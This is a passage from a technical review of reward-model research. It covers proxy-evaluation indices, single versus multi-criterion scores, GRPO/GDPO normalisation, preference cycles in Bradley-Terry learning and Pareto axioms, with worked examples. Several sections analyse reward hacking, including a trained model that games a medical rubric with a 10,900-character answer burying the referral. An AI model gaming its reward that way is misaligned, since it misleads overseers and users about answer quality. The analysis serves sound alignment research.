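Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + 1 − λ for measured criteria, and 1 − λ for unmeasured ones.

They claim that, if all criteria have the same returns to effort, D above 1 means too much effort and D below 1 too little. The worked example conflicts with this claim, because the measured criterion has D = 1, yet its effort doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. If its weight in the evaluation falls to 0.8, D is 0.9 and the index predicts that the criterion will get too little effort, but the actual effort is 0.62, nearly twice the best amount.

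The error arises because effort has a fixed total, so a criterion's effort depends on how its D compares with the others. With square-root returns, the effort on criterion i changes by a factor of

Dᵢ² / (average of D² over all criteria, weighted by their best efforts).

In the original example the average is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, which gives a factor of 2 for the measured criterion. The index therefore still ranks the criteria correctly by the proportional change in their effort, at least with these returns. It can't rank the unmeasured criteria against each other, because they all have the same value of D.

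Wang and Huang say the index can be computed before deployment, using automatic differentiation to get the weights rᵢ. But a reward model's input is text, which has no correctness variable to differentiate with respect to. Someone would have to write pairs of responses that differ only in correctness. Wang and Huang also suggest measuring how the score changes when someone edits a response, which is more practical.

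The index has not yet been tested in training. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. In the reward-lens library, Nadaf included a variant of the index that estimates how well a set of test cases detects each quality. To test this variant, Nadaf proposed leaving one quality out of the evaluation, training a policy with PPO, and checking whether the quality that the index flags is the one that gets worse. Nadaf lists this experiment as not yet run.

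The nearest evidence comes from the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Before training, deleting the critical advice from an answer lowered the summed rubric reward by only 0.9 points, far less than the gain described earlier from naming a checklist item without discussing it. After training on that reward, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. The edits predicted this kind of failure, but they estimate only how much the reward changes with an answer's content, and the index also requires the true values and λ.

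### Coverage as tools are added

The fifth axiom leads to the prediction that coverage K/N tends to zero as AI agents gain tools, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of tool pairs, which increases with the square of the number of tools. Suppose developers evaluate one quality per tool. If all pairs interact, ten tools have 10 + 45 = 55 qualities, so coverage is 18%. A hundred tools have 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 qualities, so coverage is 2%. If only a tenth of pairs interact, coverage is 69% for ten tools and 17% for a hundred.

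Wang and Huang conclude that hacking gets worse without bound as coverage falls. This conclusion assumes that the loss grows with the share of unmeasured criteria. They don't prove that, and their own model gives counterexamples. In the table, λ is still 0.5, returns are still square-root, and all criteria still have equal true value. In one column, each measured criterion has its true weight in the evaluation. In the other, the measured criteria split the total weight that all N criteria should have had.

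| Tools | Coverage | Value lost, true weights | Value lost, full weight on measured criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 73% |

When the evaluation gives each criterion its true weight, the share of value lost shrinks as tools are added. The evaluation distorts effort on only 100 of the 5,050 criteria, diminishing returns limit how much effort those criteria attract, and effort on the rest stays in the right proportions. Under these settings, the loss is largest when coverage is exactly one third, as in the example with three criteria. When the evaluation puts its full weight on a few criteria, the loss grows as Wang and Huang predict. Adding tools is therefore dangerous if the evaluation keeps the same total weight on an ever smaller part of the task.

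A simpler objection is that developers don't need a separate test for every pair of tools. If an agent has to book a flight, checking the booking catches many mistakes in how it combined a search tool with a payment tool.

### Is a single score the worst case?

Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that an evaluator with one overall score gives only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1 and the loss of information is as large as possible. The system can then improve along only one direction in the space of qualities, and all the others are uncontrolled.

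Assigning K = 1 to every evaluation with a single output changes the meaning of K. In their model, K is the number of criteria that the evaluation includes, and the system responds to a weighted sum of those criteria. That sum is one number however many criteria it includes, so K could never be greater than 1 under this reading.

The uncontrolled directions are also harmless if the score weights the qualities correctly. Wang and Huang assume that the true objective is a weighted sum, Σwᵢqᵢ. If the score uses the same weights, or any positive multiple of them, the system's weights are proportional to the true ones and nothing is lost. A change that leaves the score the same, such as gaining one unit of clarity and losing one unit of equally valuable completeness, then also leaves the true value the same. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) likewise notes that training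 on a weighted sum of several rewards is equivalent to training on one ordinary reward, so in theory keeping them separate gains nothing.

Wrong weights can reduce value as much as missing criteria. If the evaluation measures all three criteria in the earlier example but weights them 3, 1 and 1, then with λ = 0.5 the system's weights are 2, 1 and 1. These are in the same proportions as when the evaluation measured only the first criterion, so effort is still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and value is still 1.63, although K has risen from 1 to 3. An evaluation that covers two criteria with weights of 9 and 1 results in a value of 1.27, lower than in either of those cases. We can therefore infer little about the loss from K alone.

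Misweighting is a familiar error in reinforcement learning. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that lists it as one of three ways to misspecify a reward. The others are ontological errors, where the proxy uses the wrong quantities to capture a concept, and scope errors, where it measures the right quantities over too narrow a range. All three can occur with any number of outputs.

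There is also some experimental evidence that one score can work well if the judge has the right information. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 7 billion parameters on medical questions, using a single rating from 1 to 10 by another model, the judge, as the reward. When the judge saw only the question and the answer, the trained model scored 23.9% on a sample of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 35.9% when the judge also had a rubric written for the question.

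Gunjal and colleagues also tried the usual weighted sum of separate checks, which did slightly worse across their experiments than a single rating based on the whole rubric. A judge that reads the whole rubric can take account of how the items interact, which a sum with fixed weights can't do. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on similar ones. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single score also beat the sum on the separate physicians' criteria.

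### What a single score cannot do

A single score can't show which criterion a response failed. Suppose one response is correct but rude and another is polite but wrong. If both get 0.6, a developer can't tell from the scores which problem to fix.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) estimates how much more information a judge provides by comparing responses on one criterion at a time. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation identifies an unknown quantity. Suppose the probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses is a logistic function of their difference in quality. If the judge weighs K criteria equally, a difference on one criterion has only 1/K of the effect it would have if judged alone, and the verdict provides about 1/K² as much information about that difference. With ten criteria, an overall comparison provides about a hundredth as much information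 about correctness as a comparison on correctness alone. Covering all ten criteria separately takes ten comparisons, so for the same number of judgments, separate comparisons provide about ten times as much information about each criterion.

This advantage disappears if the developer only wants to know which response is better on average. In the same model, ten overall comparisons of closely matched responses estimate the average difference with the same precision as one comparison on each of the ten criteria. Separate judgments help diagnose a problem, but they don't make the estimate of the average more accurate unless judges are more reliable on narrow questions.

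*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that scoring each criterion separately reduces noise. Averaging ten scores with independent errors divides the variance of the error by ten. Averaging ten independent overall scores would do the same, so the benefit comes from collecting more scores. Neither method removes an error that all the scores share, such as a bias toward long answers.

Some of the loss that people attribute to adding rewards comes from the training algorithm. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, generates a group of responses to each prompt and normalizes each response's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that if developers add the rewards before this normalization, GRPO treats any two responses with the same total identically, which is right if the total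 is what people want.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a loss that remains even then. Suppose two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both and the other passes one, GRPO's training signals are −0.71 and 0.71. The signals are the same if the other passes both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another.

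Liu and colleagues are wrong to state that GDPO gives a nonzero signal in their other example. Three responses get 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's signal is zero. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them, but the second reward is the exact reverse of the first, so the standardised values cancel and GDPO's signal is zero too.

A single score also can't serve people who weigh the criteria differently. Suppose two responses score (5, 1) and (3, 4) for detail and simplicity. An expert who gives detail 90% of the weight values them at 4.6 and 3.1, while a beginner who gives it 30% values them at 2.2 and 3.7. No single pair of scores can rank the responses correctly for both people. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes a related argument about goals that change over time. A system that observes several rewards can learn policies for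 different future weightings while it acts on the current one. Learning those policies is much harder if the system observes only the total.

A single reward cannot express some goals, even for one person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider goals that depend on a policy's average score on each of several criteria. They prove that one reward can rank all policies correctly only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those averages.

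Suppose a policy can give answer A, which scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, or answer B, which scores the reverse. If the goal is to maximize the lower of the two average scores, the best policy chooses A or B with equal probability and averages 0.5 on each criterion. But the expected reward of that policy is the average of the rewards for A and B, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Rewarding each response by its lower score doesn't solve this, because A, B and any mixture of them would all get zero.

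Strict priorities and thresholds such as "be as helpful as possible while keeping average safety above 0.99" fail in the same way. Skalse and Abate's standard is demanding because the reward has to rank every pair of policies. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy the best, some single reward always works. They prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones too.

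A single score also can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding up more criteria doesn't help, because the sum is still a single score.

### Does compression cause hacking?

According to the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, reward hacking arises because evaluators give very different responses the same score. Wang and colleagues argue that this compression creates blind spots, that optimisation pushes the policy into them because high scores are easier to get there, and that repeated rounds of training can lead the policy and the evaluator to settle on the same blind spots.

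The hypothesis depends on optimisation. In the earlier example, where a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score, the policy drifts towards fabrication only because fabrication is easier.

Wahi objects that compression alone doesn't prove hacking will occur, and gives a small numerical example. In it, a model can produce five outputs, and the developer uses best-of-n sampling with a proxy score. The last column adds a pass-or-fail score to Wahi's two proxies.

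| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

With a single draw, the expected true reward is 0.31. Under proxy A, it rises to 0.68 as the number of draws n increases, then falls towards 0.10 once the rare output e almost always appears among the draws. Under proxy B, it drops to 0.18 with just two draws, because the output that B overrates is the most common one.

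Both proxies give all five outputs different scores, so each output can be identified from its score and nothing is compressed. The pass-or-fail score reduces the five outputs to two values, yet drawing more samples steadily raises the true reward towards 0.62. Both proxies fail because they give their highest score to a bad output. They would fail in the same way if they reported a separate number for every criterion and the developer added those numbers to get the same totals.

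## When more dimensions make the fit worse

By the Eckart–Young theorem, adding a dimension never increases the minimum error of linear heads. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that extra dimensions also have a drawback when annotators disagree. A richer hidden state lets the reward model distinguish more responses, which can expose disagreements that no single score can reproduce.

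### An exact split of the loss

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. The reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the score gap into a predicted probability q. Even perfect predictions have some loss, because annotators disagree, so Dong and colleagues study the excess over that minimum. For one pair it is the KL divergence

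KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when q equals p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

If several responses have the same hidden state, the reward model has to give them the same score. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the hidden states can't distinguish from A and B. Then

excess loss = average of KL(p‖p̃) + average of KL(p̃‖q).

The first average is the embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that people judge differently. The second is the agreement cost, the gap between the merged preferences and the probabilities that the scores imply. The split is exact because q is the same for all merged pairs, so only their average preference affects how well q fits.

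The agreement cost can be positive even when nobody disagrees about the ranking. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, so under Bradley-Terry they prefer A to C 99% of the time. The other half choose at random. The pooled figures are 70%, 70% and 74%, but scores that give 70% for the first two comparisons imply 84% for the third. A single set of scores can therefore rank the responses correctly but can't match all three probabilities.

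### Three responses in a cycle

Disagreement about the ranking itself can produce a preference cycle, which Condorcet described in the 1780s. If three equal groups of annotators rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match a probability of 2/3, a reward model needs a score gap of ln 2. It cannot have that gap for all three pairs, because the score would have to fall by a total of 3 ln 2 from A to B to C and back to A, yet return to its starting value.

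Dong and colleagues use these probabilities in an example where the hidden state has two bits, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). If the reward model sees only the first bit, A and C look identical. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3, so the merged preference is 1/2. The merged preference between A and C is also 1/2. Equal scores for all three responses match this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss for each pair of different responses is

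(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats.

With both bits, the reward model can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. But the best reward still gives them equal scores. The three score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, and the loss is the same convex function of each gap, so its average is lowest when every gap is zero. This makes the agreement cost 0.057 nats. Adding a dimension has moved the entire loss from the embedding loss to the agreement cost without changing the total.

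If the preferences were consistent, with A beating C with probability 4/5 instead of 1/3, scores could match all three probabilities, and the second bit would reduce the loss from 0.102 nats to zero. The loss from agreement would also be small if the cycle were weak. If each response beat the next with a probability of 55%, it would be only 0.005 nats.

### Which quantity rises?

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss:

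excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) P.

Here e is the mean squared difference between p and p̃. P is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every merged preference is at least 1/2 + δ, with each cycle weighted by p̃(1 − p̃) for its most lopsided pair. The margin δ can be chosen freely, and ℓ = ln[(1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)] is the score gap that corresponds to a preference of 1/2 + δ. The first term follows from Pinsker's inequality, which gives KL(p‖p̃) ≥ 2(p − p̃)². The second holds because the score gaps needed to match the merged preferences around a cycle add up to at least 3ℓ, while the actual gaps add up to zero, so the scores miss by at least ℓ on average across the three pairs.

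The bound assumes that rewards are limited in size, so that for each pair the predicted probability is no further from 1/2 than the merged preference is. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but ordinary training can violate it. Suppose A and B are tied at 50%, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. The condition requires A and B to have equal scores. But Bradley-Terry training gives A a higher score because A did better against C, and the trained model predicts that A beats B 61% of the time.

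To compare different numbers of dimensions, Dong and colleagues also assume that the representations are nested, which means that any two responses that look different with d dimensions still look different with d + 1. Then e can't rise as dimensions are added. They don't prove that P rises. They prove that

P ≥ P∞ − 3e/δ²,

where P∞ comes from the cycles in the unmerged preferences, with twice the margin. The right-hand side rises as e falls. Substituting it into the theorem gives a bound of (ℓ²/2)P∞ minus at least 22 times e, so what provably rises with the number of dimensions is a lower bound on the loss.

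The three-response cycle shows how little this can say about the loss itself. All the figures are in nats per pair of different responses.

| | One bit | Two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0.057 | 0 |
| Agreement cost of the best reward | 0 | 0.057 |
| Total excess loss | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Bound from the theorem (δ = 1/6) | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| Bound that must rise (δ = 1/12) | −0.62 | 0.004 |

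The theorem's own bound falls by two thirds when we add the second bit. The bound in the last row rises, but only from a negative number to a fourteenth of the true loss. The negative bound is uninformative because excess loss is never negative.

Nesting implies that adding a dimension never raises the lowest achievable loss. Any head that works with d dimensions can be reused with d + 1 by ignoring the new one, and it produces exactly the same scores. The only exception comes from the limit on rewards, which changes with d and could rule out the old scores, but normal training doesn't impose that limit. Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation can be suboptimal, but the nesting assumption implies that the best reward on it has a loss no higher than the best reward on any smaller representation. For these best rewards, an extra dimension can increase the agreement cost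 only if it reduces the embedding loss by at least as much.

The paper extends the theorem to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the policy's log-ratios as rewards. The bound for DPO contains 8e instead of 2e, which can't be right. Pinsker's inequality supports only 2e, and in the one-bit example 8e is 0.22 nats per pair, about four times the actual loss.

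### Experiments with jokes, sushi and dialogue

Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic data and on three real datasets. In the synthetic data, several types of annotator shared a ranking of the items but also had preferences that formed cycles when pooled. They gave each item a random binary code and let the reward depend only on the first d bits, so items that shared those bits formed a group with a single score.

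The real datasets were Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). The researchers embedded each joke, sushi type or response with a small pretrained sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They repeated the Jester and Sushi experiments with a second encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2.

In every case the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as dimensions were added. Dong and colleagues report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, but say only that this may be true for MT-Bench. They don't name a best dimension for any dataset, and "often" implies that the total was not always lowest at an intermediate dimension.

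Adding dimensions can't raise the total if the groups are nested and the scores are optimal, so a rise means that one of these conditions failed. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with a shrinking step size, which may have stopped short of the optimum when there were many groups. Starting each fit from the scores for the previous dimension would test this, since the total should then never rise.

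The DPO curves have a simpler explanation. They come from one fixed policy, with its implied rewards averaged within each group. Smaller groups average away less of the policy's rewards, so if those rewards predict people's choices badly, the total rises. The curves don't show what would happen if someone trained a policy with more dimensions.

These results are also hard to apply to large reward models, because the theory counts two responses as merged only if their hidden states are exactly equal. When the hidden state is only a few bits, many jokes share the same one. When its coordinates are real-valued, two different responses almost never share a hidden state, even if it has only one coordinate. The embedding loss is then practically zero at any width, so widening the hidden state can't expose further disagreements. The theory also allows the head to be any function, whereas a standard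 reward model has a linear head, and the theory would count much of what limits a linear head as agreement cost.

Extra dimensions can also make a reward model worse by letting it fit noise in a small training set. These experiments don't test for that, because they measure the loss on the same preferences used to fit the scores.

A wider hidden state still can't remove the error caused by a real cycle. How large that error is for language models is an open question. Many preference datasets can't be used to measure it because they have only two responses per prompt, so they can't contain a cycle among responses to the same prompt. Measuring it would require several responses to each prompt and enough annotators to estimate every pairwise probability.

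### Repeated rounds of training

Dong and colleagues argue that training the network and the head together isn't guaranteed to find the best number of dimensions. In their model, each round fits a reward to the current responses and then multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the update.

They prove that the resulting change in e equals the covariance between a pair's squared error and the factor by which the update multiplies its frequency. Suppose half the pairs have a squared error of 0.04 and half have 0.01, so e is 0.025. If the update makes the first half 1.5 times as common and the second half 0.5 times as common, e rises to 0.0325. If it does the reverse, e falls to 0.0175. Fitting the reward doesn't determine which happens. A similar formula gives the change in the frequency of cycles.

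They also show that if the process settles, every response that still occurs must have the same reward, since any difference would change the frequencies again. In a ten-round synthetic experiment, the total loss and the embedding error rose, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension.

The result about settling depends on each update in the model building on the last without any penalty for drifting from the original policy. Standard RLHF includes such a penalty, and with it training can settle while responses still have different rewards. The analysis also doesn't cover the usual form of joint training, in which the network and head learn together from a fixed set of comparisons. In that setting the training loss equals the total plus a constant, so no separate mechanism is needed to balance the total's two parts.

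### Criteria as voters

The voters in a preference cycle can be criteria instead of people. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each criterion as a voter that picks the response that better meets it. This suits methods like Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons. At a minimum, we might ask such a system to satisfy Pareto optimality, which means that if response A is better than response B on every criterion, A should get the higher reward.

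A sum of accurate criterion scores with positive weights always meets this standard, but a reward learned from comparisons may not. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear head trained with Bradley-Terry on fixed hidden states can rank one response above another even when every voter prefers the second.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden state consists of a helpfulness score and a safety score, and three principles vote on each comparison, two of them for the more helpful response and one for the safer response. The training data contain two kinds of pair:

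| Advantage in helpfulness | Disadvantage in safety | Votes for the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 of 3 |

The votes record which response is better but not by how much, so both kinds of pair call for a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69. The only linear reward with this gap for both is

0.46 × helpfulness − 0.23 × safety.

The second kind of pair has only half the advantage in helpfulness, so the reward compensates by counting the loss of safety as a benefit. A response that is better by 1 in helpfulness and by 3 in safety then scores 0.23 lower. Adding pairs like this to the data would help, but a few are not enough. With a thousand pairs of each original kind and one pair of this new kind, on which all three principles agree, the trained reward still ranks the new pair incorrectly.

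This hidden state has a dimension for each criterion and represents both perfectly, so the rank bound allows exact scores for both. The failure comes from learning the combined reward from votes. It is more serious than a small error in the loss, because a policy trained on this reward would learn to be less safe even where that doesn't make it more helpful.

The example depends on which pairs are in the data, but Ge and colleagues' proof works even when no comparisons are missing. It uses six responses in two dimensions, and every voter ranks all six. Two of the responses are so close together that the comparison between them barely affects the loss. The other comparisons then determine the direction of the reward, and that direction can rank those two responses in the wrong order.

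### More flexible rewards and more even data

The failure disappears if the reward model can assign any score to any response and the data include equally many comparisons of every pair. Bradley-Terry training then ranks the responses by their total votes against all the others. If A is better than B on every criterion, A gets at least as many votes as B against each other response and wins their direct comparison, so A ranks higher. In this case, more flexibility can make the reward better.

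Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed degree makes a polynomial reward flexible enough to guarantee Pareto optimality. For any degree k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses on which the best reward violates Pareto optimality, which is four responses for a linear reward and 112 for one of degree ten. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the weights have a suitable finite limit, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers.

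In these proofs, the responses are chosen after the reward model is fixed, so the proofs don't rule out that a more flexible model would do better on a given dataset. They also rely on two responses that are almost identical. A linear reward makes the same error on every pair that differs in the same direction, however large the difference, while a polynomial or a network may make it only in a small region where the difference in quality is tiny.

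Changing the data can restore the guarantee for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality holds for every possible pair, including pairs outside the training data, if the differences between compared responses are spread uniformly over all directions and have the same length. At least two criteria must also point in different directions. Because such data is symmetric, a criterion's loss falls whenever the reward turns towards that criterion's direction without changing length. If the reward violated Pareto optimality, moving in some direction would raise the score on every criterion but not the reward. Turning the reward towards that direction would bring it closer to every criterion and lower the total loss, so the original reward could not have minimised the loss. In the example with helpfulness and safety, this rules out a negative weight on either.

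The guarantee needs both conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in which the directions are uniform but the lengths depend on direction, and the guarantee fails. They completed the proof with GPT-6. The abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* made the stronger claim that uniform coverage of the embedding space was enough for broad classes of training losses. Equalising the lengths alone isn't enough either. In the helpfulness and safety example, rescaling both kinds of difference to length 1 changes the reward to 0.35 × helpfulness − 0.63 × safety, which penalises safety even more.

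Uniform coverage would be hard to achieve in a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates. Real responses differ mostly along far fewer directions, and giving some comparisons more weight can't add directions missing from the data. Developers might get further by covering the directions that correspond to their criteria, but Hollender and Kraiczy leave this targeted data collection to future work.

When the majority preferences of the criteria form a consistent ranking, the reward may not follow that ranking, even if the data is perfectly uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following the majority is always desirable. If 51% of votes follow one criterion and 49% another, following the majority everywhere means ignoring the second criterion entirely, and a small change in the votes would reverse the outcome.

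Another option is to change how the votes are combined. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top. It fills each position with the response that beats the most others by majority vote, choosing only among responses that still allow a linear reward to produce the ranking without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, but it requires solving roughly n² small optimisation problems for n responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that learns a linear reward and can also handle incomplete rankings and preference cycles. On synthetic and real data, it violated the two requirements less often than linear Bradley-Terry training.
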